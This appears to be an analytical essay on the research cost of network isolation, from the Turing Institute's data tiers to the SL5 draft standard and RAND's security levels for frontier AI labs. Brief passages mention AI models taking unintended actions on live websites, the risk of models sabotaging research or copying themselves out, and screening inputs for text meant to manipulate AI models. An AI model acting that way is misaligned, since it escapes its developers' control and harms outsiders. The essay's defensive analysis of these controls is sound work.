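When Japan and Singapore loosened their separation rules, they kept barriers around sensitive systems and built easier ways for staff to reach the internet. A laboratory can plan such routes before it isolates anyone. Keeping work off the high side can usually help most, because a task on the low side needs no transfers. Researchers who must work on the high side need quick ways to bring in software and take out results. Each of these routes also gives an attacker or a careless colleague a new way through the boundary.

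### Sorting work by sensitivity

In the earlier example of a site with slow procedures and no AI tools, a researcher lost about 31% of her output. If only a fifth of her work needs the high side and she loses nothing on the rest, the loss falls to about 6%. The actual loss would be somewhat higher, because she would spend time moving between the two networks.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, based its 2019 design on this kind of sorting. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* defines five tiers with different controls. The institute now mostly uses its secure system for two of the middle tiers.

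| Tier | Material | Software in the 2019 design | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public, or harmless if published | Straight from the internet | Usually kept outside the secure system |
| 2 | Confidential, but a leak would do little damage | Full mirror, at most six weeks behind | Packages fetched through a proxy |
| 3 | Personal data, or sensitive commercial and political material | Approved packages only | Approved packages only, with a list for each project |
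| 4 | Data that could endanger people or attract foreign spies | Approved packages only | Refused |

The design treats excessive caution as a security risk, because strict rules for harmless data encourage workarounds such as copying files to a personal laptop. These rules also put some people off joining a project. But an organisation that supplies data has little reason to object to strict rules, since it loses no working time and can blame the researchers if results are late. The researchers, in turn, suffer less from a leak than the supplier does.

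For work that is likely to be Tier 2 or above, the lead researcher, the supplier and an independent referee have to agree on the tier. If they can't agree and go ahead anyway, they must use the highest tier that any of them proposed. The referee can therefore prevent overclassification only by persuading whoever proposed the highest tier to accept a lower one.

Sorting can also put material in too low a tier. For example, a study of public social media posts might produce a list of people who seem to have an undiagnosed neurological disease. The design therefore classifies each piece of work by its expected results as well as its input files.

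The institute has since tightened some controls and relaxed others. The 2019 design forbade copying text out of Tier 2 but left it technically possible. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls*, the system now blocks copying and pasting at that tier, which also stops password managers from filling in logins. A researcher's home can now count as a suitable place for Tier 3 work if nobody else can see the screen. It is hard to tell whether the design made anyone more productive. The institute reports in its self-assessment that it has no formal process for measuring how well its information governance works.

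### Programming on the low side

Researchers can often write their programs outside a secure environment even if the data have to stay inside. With OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, they test an analysis on made-up records and then submit it to run on real ones. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) mentions this approach. The study is based on interviews with 22 operators of secure research environments, most of them in the UK.

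A researcher who writes and debugs code outside the secure environment, using made-up records, can use the web, AI tools and colleagues' advice, and import the code only when it's ready. But made-up records rarely have all the oddities of real ones, so some bugs appear only inside the environment. Kavianpour and colleagues heard that importing code after each small change could be extremely time-consuming. The Turing Institute runs a code-sharing server inside each project's environment, so researchers can make small corrections there.

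The new risk is that code on the low side may reveal what the high side is used for. This risk is serious where the method itself is secret, but minor in a study of hospital admissions, because the researchers will publish their methods anyway.

### Mirrors, scans and signatures

Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe working in a secure room in Edinburgh, where they filled in seven forms to get specialist packages for R, a statistics language. Those packages depended on others, which took two more forms. Some packages then didn't work with the installed version of RStudio, the program they used to run R, so they had to fill in a tenth form. A mirror of R's public package store would have replaced at least nine of those forms with ordinary commands.

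A mirror can also bring in a malicious update. If it waits a few weeks before copying new versions, somebody outside may discover the problem first. But waiting delays security fixes and the new features researchers often want. The Turing design allows a delay of up to six weeks but lets critical fixes through sooner. An attacker could present a malicious update as an urgent fix, so someone should check each urgent fix individually.

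For Tier 3, the design recommends approving packages by qualities that are easy to check, such as how many people develop and use them and how often updates appear. This saves reviewers from reading all the code. It also favours popular packages, so a new tool that only five laboratories use would probably fail, even if the researcher needs it.

The institute now usually fetches packages through a *proxy*, a server that passes each request on to the public store. This gives researchers the latest version immediately but leaves a live connection to the outside. A malicious program inside could hide stolen data in the names of the packages it requests, unless the proxy refuses any name that isn't on an approved list. The institute uses a local mirror for its most sensitive projects, and a site with a true air gap has to use one too.

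Organisations can mirror web pages as well. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a stored copy of the web. Human researchers could search such a copy too, though it wouldn't include very recent pages, such as a bug report posted that morning.

A researcher's own code isn't in any public store, so it has to enter through an *airlock*. In the Turing design, she gets temporary permission to put files into a holding area but can't read anything there. She then loses access while a reviewer checks the files, after which people inside the secure environment can read them. The operators interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues check file sizes and types, scan for viruses and dangerous code, and test programs on a sealed-off machine.

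The reviewer can finish by signing the file cryptographically, so that every machine inside can confirm it hasn't changed since. One review then serves all users, and an auditor can search for unsigned programs automatically. But a signature proves only that someone approved the file. A thief with the signing key could approve anything, and a hurried reviewer may sign code she hasn't understood.

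### Moving files between networks

A one-way link has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no hardware for sending data back. Livermore's link is much faster than its tapes. A link that only carries data into the secure network can't leak secrets, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends, but it can still bring in malicious software.

Cross-domain transfer systems add checks and can work in both directions. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists 13 principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They cover attacks hidden in a file's content, unauthorised exports and the security of the system itself. A common defence against hidden attacks is to convert each file to a simple format and discard everything else. This removes hidden code, but also the formulas in a spreadsheet.

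These systems work best on messages with a fixed format, such as a temperature reading, because anything unusual stands out. Research files vary much more, so more of them need a human check. The transfer system is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over has a path between the networks. The cyber centre published new guidance in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the guidance is meant to make the technology simpler and safer to adopt.

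### Checking what leaves

Reviewing results before they leave a secure environment is the hardest step to speed up. In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, Welpton (2025) reports that UK users who had gained access found imports and outputs the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the process. At the Office for National Statistics, two people independently check every output from a service with potentially more than 5,000 researchers, according to the *SOAR* page from DARE UK, a British programme on sensitive data. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes a system where the data owner still reviews outputs by hand.

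None of the operators whom Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed thought software could yet replace human checkers, and only two used automated tools for exports. A checker has to look for hidden material, such as white text on a white page, and compare each output with earlier ones. A table about 26 patients and a later one about 27 may both look safe, but the difference between them can reveal one person's information. A laboratory with technical secrets has a similar problem when two results are harmless separately but reveal a secret together.

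AI models are even harder to export safely, because a model is a huge set of numbers and may contain some of its training data. A researcher could hide data in a model deliberately or include it by accident. Five of the 22 operators allowed people to export AI models and eight prohibited it. Source code was less of a problem, and 14 of 19 environments allowed its export.

Simple file formats make checking easier. HIC, which runs a secure environment in Dundee, asks for plain tables instead of Excel files. HIC says in *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE* that researchers should expect simple requests to take one to three days, with checks only on weekdays. The Office for National Statistics has tested a tool that does part of the checking, though DARE UK doesn't say how much time it saved. An automated checker makes the same mistake every time, so a dishonest researcher who finds a mistake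 can keep exploiting it.

### How a full queue leads to workarounds

The time a request takes depends heavily on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. Suppose requests arrive at random, the time each check takes also varies at random, and a team deals with them one at a time. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from request to release is

mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

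where capacity and arrivals are both in requests per day. The table assumes an eight-hour working day.

| Arrivals a day | Capacity a day | Mean time | Requests that take over half a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 hour | 2% |
| 44 | 48 | 2 hours | 14% |
| 46 | 48 | 4 hours | 37% |
| 47 | 48 | 8 hours | 61% |
| 40 | 41 | 8 hours | 61% |

If a team can handle 48 requests a day, each request takes an eighth of a day when 40 arrive and a full day when 47 arrive. Seven extra requests therefore make everyone wait eight times as long. Losing a little staff time causes the same delay, as the last row shows, because 70 minutes of meetings a day reduces the team's capacity from 48 requests to 41.

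Suppose researchers start looking for a workaround once a request has taken half a day. At 40 requests a day, fewer than one a day takes that long, but at 47 about 28 do, and each gives somebody a reason to photograph a screen or borrow a colleague's access. People who find a workaround may stop submitting requests, which shortens the queue. A manager who sees acceptable waiting times may then conclude that she has enough reviewers.

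Delays from a reviewer's absence can continue after the reviewer returns. If two reviewers can each handle 24 requests a day and 40 arrive daily, a backlog of about 80 builds up when one takes a week off. When she returns, the pair can clear only eight more requests a day than arrive, so they need another two weeks to catch up. Iveson and Deary once waited 40 days for a dataset that staff had already extracted, because the centre was short-staffed. The centre later raised its target for checking interim results from 5 working days to 10, and its target for final results from 15 to 20.

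A manager can calculate the daily capacity she needs by adding 1 ÷ (target mean time in days) to the expected daily arrivals. If 40 requests arrive a day and the target is two hours, or a quarter of a working day, she needs capacity for 44 a day. She should use arrivals from a busy week, since an average would understate demand in the days before a deadline.

Reducing the number of submissions works as well as adding staff. If 15% of submissions fail and are resubmitted, 40 new requests a day become about 47 submissions. In Welpton's survey, more than 80% of respondents valued their training, and researchers thought it helped them prepare outputs for release. A tool that safely cleared seven simple tables a day would also cut the mean time from a day to an hour, even if it couldn't handle anything difficult.

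Some operators limit the number of exports or charge for frequent use, and one allowed student projects only two exports. This protects reviewers' time, but researchers may then put everything into one very large request that takes longer to check.

### AI models inside isolated networks

Staff on an isolated network can use an AI model if someone installs a copy there. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year and had OpenAI's o3 model running on it by late August, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, share the machine. The agency that oversees the laboratories said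 it was using AI to analyse diagnostic data and improve experimental designs.

Air-gapped government clouds can serve many sites because a vendor runs the services for all of them. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on one for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought in early 2026 to extend its agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to classified networks.

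Some secure government services are not isolated. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that GPT-5.6 became available in August 2026 through an authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise, an ordinary cloud service with extra security. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which has 3 million users, offers ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified work. Access still took time. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, gave a launch date five months later.

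These delays matter because models improve quickly. If a site installs each model five months after its release and replaces it once a year, its researchers use models between 5 and 17 months old, or 11 months on average. A laboratory that still relied on o3 in late 2026 would be several generations behind. Installing new models every three months would reduce the average to 6.5 months, but each model needs a security check, a large transfer and enough computing power. An isolated site also can't use the vendor's spare machines when demand is high.

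A local model can replace many web searches, explain error messages and write code, so it can recover part of the large loss estimated earlier for working without AI. It may help most with half-remembered facts. One programmer working offline couldn't recall the name of a German who had saved many Chinese people from massacre in the 1930s. An offline copy of Wikipedia didn't help, because searching it requires knowing roughly what to type. A small language model on the programmer's computer supplied the name, John Rabe.

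The same programmer found documentation the biggest obstacle. Most projects don't offer a manual that is easy to download and search, and a model can't make up for that if it can't answer questions about the library reliably. Some software also doesn't work without a connection. A model can't supply a missing package or results that a rival laboratory published yesterday, and it can't replace a conversation with an outside expert. Staff can use a commercial coding assistant only if its vendor agrees to install it inside the isolated network.

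Refusals can also be a bigger problem on an isolated network. If a chatbot refuses a legitimate question about plutonium, a researcher on the open internet can try another, but a researcher on an isolated network may have only one model. The Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents that Biddle obtained. OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the final contract doesn't include it. A model that refuses less would save honest researchers time, but it would also give more help to a malicious insider.

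Sharing one model between compartments creates another new risk. If the model can search everybody's files, a researcher may get an answer based on material she isn't allowed to see. The site can prevent this by giving the model only the access of the person using it, but she then misses connections between projects that a wider search would find.

### Rehearsing an air gap

Yonatan Cale, who worked for about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network, thinks such a network can be made reasonably comfortable to use if the employer starts early. In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), he suggests doing the slow preparatory work first, such as laying extra network cables that nobody uses yet. An AI company could also record which websites staff visit, with their consent, and look for a substitute for each. For example, it could download Wikipedia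 and buy some employees a separate computer for social media.

A company that starts early on security can try new tools while the old ones are still available. If engineers find a secure way of handling model weights too awkward, they can go back to their usual method while the security team improves the new one. Cale argues that the same problem would do far more damage in an emergency, when the company would have to impose whatever it could build quickly. A company that starts early can also allow working from home for now and test whether a second secure office nearer to people's homes would suit them. One that starts late will probably ban working from home.

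The Pentagon banned USB drives before troops with slow connections had a good replacement, which supports this argument. But a rehearsal costs money and takes up the security team's attention even if the company never needs the air gap. A list of websites can also be misleading, because a page that an engineer visits once a year may be the one they need to fix a failed system.

Easy access to the open network also hides some problems, because engineers will probably return to it for their hardest tasks, which are the cases planners most need to know about. The company could end the rehearsal by disconnecting one team for two or three weeks, allowing only emergency access and recording every use. This would also show how many reviewers the company needs. If a team of ten submits a total of eight requests a day after the first week, when it will have asked for all its basic tools, a laboratory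 of 50 similar people should expect about 40 requests a day.

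## What isolation would demand of a frontier AI developer

A rehearsal is most useful if the company knows which rules it is preparing for. Two documents from 2026 set out such rules for AI developers. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues mainly protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers the methods behind the models. Neither estimates how much research a developer would lose, but the rules are specific enough for a reader to tell which tasks they would slow.

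### Five levels of protection

Both documents use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024, which ranks protection by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with their own access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
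| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines each of its first four security levels by the attacker a system can "likely" stop, but says only that a system at the highest level, SL5, could "plausibly be claimed" to stop its attacker.

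The matching levels for methods, ISL1 to ISL5, are based on the same five attackers. A developer can choose a different level for each kind of secret. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its methods at ISL2 because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though according to the draft this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. A finished standard would add most of the controls that governments already use for highly sensitive systems, so the draft understates the eventual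 burden.

### A researcher's day at SL5

The protected network is air-gapped, and every computer that can reach it is in a *Red Zone*, a room built to a version of the SCIF standards. The room has no windows, and researchers enter through a pair of interlocking doors and follow the usual SCIF routines. They don't need to live near the data centre, because encrypted links can connect several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco.

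Meetings are harder because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. Nolan's colleagues at the counterterrorism center could at least hold secure video calls. At SL5, a researcher can message a colleague in another city about protected work, but the microphone ban seems to rule out even voice calls, so one of them would have to travel to talk.

At least two authorised people must be in the room at all times. This rule is a considerable burden for a small office but hardly affects a large one. Suppose three authorised people share a Red Zone, and each is there for a random 70% of the working day. For about 19% of the day, only one of them would be there, and that person would have to leave. With ten people this would almost never happen during the day, but nobody could stay late alone to finish an experiment.

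Vetting may be a bigger problem. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and lets only those at the highest level enter a Red Zone without an escort. It describes that level as being for custodians of the weights. But researchers can reach the network only from Red Zones, so those at lower levels would need an escort whenever they worked on it. If one escort can watch five people, 100 such researchers would need 20 escorts, all vetted to the highest level.

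The developer could instead vet every researcher to that level. Each researcher would fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the US government's, and investigators would interview her and her referees. She would repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions after leaving the company. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be thorough enough to stop the most capable states, and list government involvement as an open question.

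The table follows a researcher through some common tasks.

| Task | Where she does it | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a new paper | Ordinary office | Nothing, unless she needs it on the protected network |
| Trying an idea on a small, low-risk model | Protected network | Secure room; screening of anything she brings in |
| Asking the protected model for help with code | Protected network, which passes the request to an enclave | A limit on how fast answers can come out |
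| Fine-tuning the protected model | Enclave | Testing and signing of all code; no interactive coding |
| Studying how the protected model works inside | Enclave | The same, and most of the raw data has to stay there |
| Letting customers use the protected model | Not possible on this network | – |

The last row follows from the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues designed the regime chiefly for a company whose models do much of its AI research, and they expect such models to be worth more for research than for sale. A developer that also wants to sell a model would have to run a copy somewhere less secure, where a thief could try to steal the same weights.

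### Screening what comes in

Everything from outside stays in a separate staging area until software has checked it for attacks. The software looks for viruses and for text or images designed to manipulate an AI model, so the check covers anything a model might read, including training data, test questions and code.

People then review what the software flags. Suppose a team brings in 10 million web pages, the software flags 0.1% of them, and each flagged page takes two minutes to review. The review would take 333 hours. At 1%, it would take 3,333 hours, or nearly two years for one full-time reviewer. A large training set has far more than 10 million pages, so a developer would have to use the draft's other option and review only a sample. The developer might then have to give up the flagged pages that nobody reviewed.

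The draft says that the best available screening can't reliably stop the sophisticated attackers SL5 is meant to protect against. It still requires the screening, along with research to improve it. Until that research succeeds, the developer would accept delays for screening that may not stop those attackers, though it should still catch cruder attacks.

### The looser zone for experiments

The draft applies its strictest rules, the rule on signed code and the ban on interactive coding, only inside *weight enclaves*. These are the parts of the protected network that hold the most capable models and everything that needs direct access to their weights.

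Outside the enclaves but still behind the air gap, researchers and AI models can run code that hasn't been through full human review. They run it in confined environments, which are separate physical or virtual machines with few privileges. If an experiment goes wrong or contains something malicious, the damage should stay on that machine. As long as an experiment doesn't need the protected weights directly, a researcher can change a line and run it again much as she would on an open network.

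How much the enclaves slow a team therefore depends on its work. A researcher who tests training methods on small models could spend most of the week in the looser zone and send only the final version to an enclave. A researcher who works on the largest model can't, because the behaviour she studies may not appear in a small one.

The looser zone also contains much of the developer's research code. That code is so small compared with the weights that a limit on outbound data wouldn't keep it in. Its protection depends on the outer air gap, the secure rooms and the vetting of staff.

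### What fits through a slow line

Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit on an enclave's outbound data to each developer, since it depends on the size of the model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them out would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds ≈ 231 days

A thief who used the line's full capacity for 231 days would block everyone else's work and surely attract attention. If he used a tenth of it to avoid notice, he would need more than six years. But he might be able to compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and then copying them at full capacity would take 58 days. The developer should therefore base the limit on the size of a compressed copy.

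The line handles text easily. A 50-page report of about 150 kilobytes takes a second and a half to send. Over a day the line can carry 8.6 gigabytes, or about 43 megabytes (some 7 million words) for each of 200 researchers. People who mainly ask the model questions and read its answers would rarely notice the limit.

AI models doing research might fill the line. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English takes up about four bytes, so the line carries about 25,000 tokens a second. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, 500 copies fill the line. A company that automates its research may want to run many thousands.

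The draft suggests removing the models' reasoning from the text that leaves the enclave, since most of what they write may be reasoning that nobody outside needs to read. If reasoning makes up 90% of the text, removing it lets the same line serve 5,000 copies. The draft also suggests that the strongest model could send out only a plan, which weaker models in the looser zone would carry out. Both measures save capacity, but people who read a model's reasoning to check for misbehaviour would have to do so inside the enclave.

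Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, produces much more data. For example, a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token would generate 2 megabytes per token. The numbers for a 1,000-token text would take five and a half hours to leave the enclave, and those for a million tokens would take 231 days, as long as the weights themselves.

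The researcher can avoid this by analysing the numbers inside and exporting only a summary. A table of 10,000 results takes less than half a second to export. The ban on interactive coding is harder to avoid, because she often doesn't know which summary she wants until she has looked at the data. On an open network she might make a plot, notice something odd and try another plot ten minutes later, which allows 48 attempts in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing take two hours each time, she gets four. She can submit several versions at once, but that doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the one before.

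A signed analysis tool with adjustable settings would recover some of the lost attempts, since she could change the settings without changing the code. But a more flexible tool would also let an attacker do more. The draft warns that someone might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out.

Isolation would most disrupt training one model across several sites. An enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too big for the slow line has to travel on encrypted disks. If the sites exchange updates as large as the weights, a courier who takes a day is 231 times as fast as the line, but even that is very slow because sites normally exchange updates continually during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one kind of training might work with a daily exchange by disk, and accept that the rule might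 make training across sites infeasible. The rule would hardly affect a developer with one enormous data centre, but a developer that has spread its chips over several sites might have to redesign its training or give up the largest runs.

### Why protecting ideas restricts people more

People can explain a method in conversation, so a slow network connection can't keep it secret. RAND's rules for protecting methods therefore focus on whom researchers talk to, where they work and what they carry. The table shows some of the changes from ISL3 to ISL5. Each level keeps the previous level's rules unless it replaces them with stricter ones.

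| | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Company devices only; almost no USB drives | No Wi-Fi or personal electronics in secure areas | No change |
| AI coding assistants | No ban on cloud services | None that send data to an outside vendor | No change |
| Place of work | Remote work on company devices | Remote work only from approved fixed locations | Secure company premises only, possibly with housing on site |
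| Compartments | Code names, lists of authorised people and monitoring of transfers | Separate encryption keys for each | Staff in the most sensitive ones can't work in others |
| Life outside work | Background screening | Approval for foreign travel; disclosure of relationships that could create conflicts or allow coercion; review of publications | Tighter limits on travel; government clearance or an equivalent |

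The ban on outside coding assistants should hurt an AI developer less than other isolated organisations, because it can run its own model inside the network. It would lose only the difference in quality between its own model and any competitor's model its engineers prefer, which would be small for a company with one of the best coding models. Sharing one assistant between compartments remains a risk, and security staff at AI companies are increasingly worried about it, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

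The study illustrates the compartments with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how the mix of data affects the efficiency of another team's training recipe.

At ISL1, a researcher messages a colleague on another team and reads the full recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, a member of the other team writes a version that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel, which triggers an alert because the two compartments haven't exchanged anything before. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

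At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question to administrators who aren't cleared to know the technical details. Two researchers on the other side write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a disk to a handover point under a two-person rule.

RAND gives no times for these steps. If an exchange took two working days at ISL5, five questions would take two weeks, while a conversation might have settled them in half an hour. The answers may also be worse, because the people who write them can't talk to Dr. Chen about what she is trying to decide. They may answer the question she asked when a different one would have been more useful.

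The Los Alamos physicists' objection also applies to the bar on working across compartments, since somebody has to combine the architecture, the data and the training recipe into one model. RAND's rule covers only the most sensitive compartments and allows a person to work in a closely related set of them. A developer could therefore put everyone who designs the next model into one large compartment. Those people could work together normally, but a spy among them would learn almost everything.

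ISL5 also limits access to people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons. A developer with many foreign researchers would have to move them to other work or lose them. It could apply the rule to only a few methods, but then its foreign researchers couldn't help improve the methods that matter most.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels partly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts, and it adjusted the levels by comparing the experts' ratings of attacks with their ratings of defences.

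The experts largely agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, and on the importance of compartments and personnel security. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the cost in a particular organisation. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive.

The workshop didn't test the belief that costs would be high, and the ratings were about security, not research output. RAND lists one expert in AI research, one in AI safety and 18 in branches of security, though some people had more than one speciality. Few of them could have said from experience what it would be like to train a model under these rules. A group of AI researchers would have had more of that experience, but they might have exaggerated the inconvenience because they would bear it.

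Professional background also seems to have affected opinions about securing buildings. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against attacks by states. The intelligence specialists have seen more of these attacks, but they have also spent their careers in organisations that routinely pay for such defences.

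### What developers do today

Frontier developers are well short of SL5. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their protection at roughly SL3. Companies' own documents give some details, and Anthropic's are the most informative of those considered here.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and meant to protect the model's weights from sophisticated non-state attackers. In its announcement, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers ran only approved programs. Both requirements are milder than related rules in the SL5 draft.

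Anthropic also began to limit outbound data from the systems that hold its weights, and called these limits "preliminary". The limits relied on detection. An attempt to copy the weights would create unusual traffic, which security systems could detect and block. The hard cap in the draft would protect the weights even if nobody noticed the theft. Anthropic expected to lower its limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

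In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Unlike the limits on outbound data, which protect the model, this restriction protects outsiders from it. The suspension doesn't take researchers' own computers offline, but to test how a model behaves on the web they now need a simulation or a stored copy, such as the one OpenAI uses in training, and a stored page can't respond to what the model does.

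The SL5 draft also covers the danger that models might sabotage research or copy themselves out. It argues that defences against spies would stop much of this too, but version 0.1 contains no measures specifically against it.

Less information is available about other companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's policy for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was describing the 2025 versions of these policies, and a company's actual security can be better than it has promised. Nevo also led the work on RAND's original scale and co-wrote RAND's study of methods, so these sources come from an overlapping group of people.

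Developers have a good reason to publish little about their security, since a list of defences also helps attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of the company's current protections for that reason, though all full-time employees can read the complete version. With so little published, outsiders can't easily tell exactly how far any company is from SL4 or SL5.

### Evidence on the cost so far

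The only large figure is Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and start with small pilots that run models without training them. He argues that developing the security tools doesn't slow AI progress by itself, because nobody has to use them yet. This is reasonable for the development stage, but it doesn't cover the months after a company starts using the tools.

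There is no figure for how much of researchers' time isolation would take. Anthropic reported that limiting outbound data had forced it to understand how data left its systems, which made attacks easier to detect, but it didn't report how many jobs the limits delayed. That omission doesn't show that the delays were small, because a company announcing new protections has more reason to mention the benefit than the delays. In a separate report on security rules for AI developers, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. That effect on competition needs its own estimate.

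Outside evaluators would lose time too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that security concerns shouldn't hinder safety-critical third-party tests. At SL5, an outside tester would need an escort in the Red Zone, and the developer would have to test and sign any of her code that used the weights directly. The developer would therefore see those tests before she ran them, which is awkward if she is there to check its claims. She could test the model's answers through the slow line without showing anyone her code, but she couldn't examine the model's internal workings that way.

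Anthropic introduced its limits on outbound data a year and a half ago, so they have probably blocked some jobs by now. Publishing the number of blocked jobs and how long staff waited for exceptions would reveal little to an attacker. The data would cover only one control, at a much lower level than SL5, but it would come from researchers at a frontier developer doing their normal work.

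## Estimating the total for an AI developer and judging whether it can last

Until a developer publishes such data, anyone estimating the total has to rely on assumptions. This example uses a company with 1,000 researchers. Dean (2025) estimated in *Security Forecast* that about this many people had broad access to a leading US developer's methods in late 2024.

### Three regimes for 1,000 researchers

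Under *weights-only limits*, the company caps outbound data from the machines that hold its strongest models and requires two people to approve access to the weights, but everyone's computer stays connected to the internet. A *two-zone network* adds an air-gapped high side for work on the strongest models. Researchers do everything else on a low side with internet access. Under *full isolation*, they do all their research on the high side, in secure rooms and small compartments.

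| | Weights-only limits | Two-zone network | Full isolation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Sourced (Dean) |
| Loss from time on procedure | 1% | 6.25% | 10% | Assumed |
| Loss from missing tools and information | 1% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
| Loss from waiting | 2% | 5% | 15% | Assumed |
| Output left | 96% | 80% | 61% | Calculated |
| Loss in researchers' output | 40 people | 200 people | 390 people | Calculated |

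The 6.25% is half an hour of an eight-hour day. The 10% for missing tools follows if a researcher spends 40% of her time on the high side and gets a quarter less done there. For full isolation, the time on procedure comes from the hypothetical SCIF day. The 20% for missing tools and information falls between two of the measured losses: 15% for economists without a secure data room on campus and 30% for biochemists cut off from foreign research. The 20% figure assumes the company runs its own AI model inside the boundary, since going without AI tools could otherwise be the largest loss. The figures for weights-only limits and for waiting are guesses.

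Each loss applies to the output that the others leave, so the remaining shares multiply. For the two-zone network,

0.9375 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.80

Adding the losses would give almost the same answer here, 21% instead of 20%, but 45% instead of 39% for full isolation. Multiplying assumes that the losses are independent, so it overstates the loss for a researcher who fills in one form while she waits for a decision on another.

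The company would have to hire 250 researchers to make up for the lost output of 200, because the new people would lose a fifth of their output too. Under full isolation, it would have to hire more than 600, vet them all, and find them desks in secure rooms.

If every assumed loss were half as large, the two-zone network would reduce output by 10% and full isolation by 21%. If every loss were one and a half times as large, the reductions would be 29% and 54%. Well-run full isolation could therefore reduce output less than a badly run two-zone network, so the speed of the approved routes may matter as much as the choice of regime.

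The low figure for weights-only limits has some support. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, it said it had introduced its 2025 protections, which included limits on outbound data, alone and at reasonable cost to the company. But weights-only limits also protect less, because a cap on outbound data does little to stop people from using a model where it is. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor.

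### From lost output to delay

AI progress also depends on computing power, which security procedures don't directly reduce. A common simplification is

pace of progress = √(labour × computing power)

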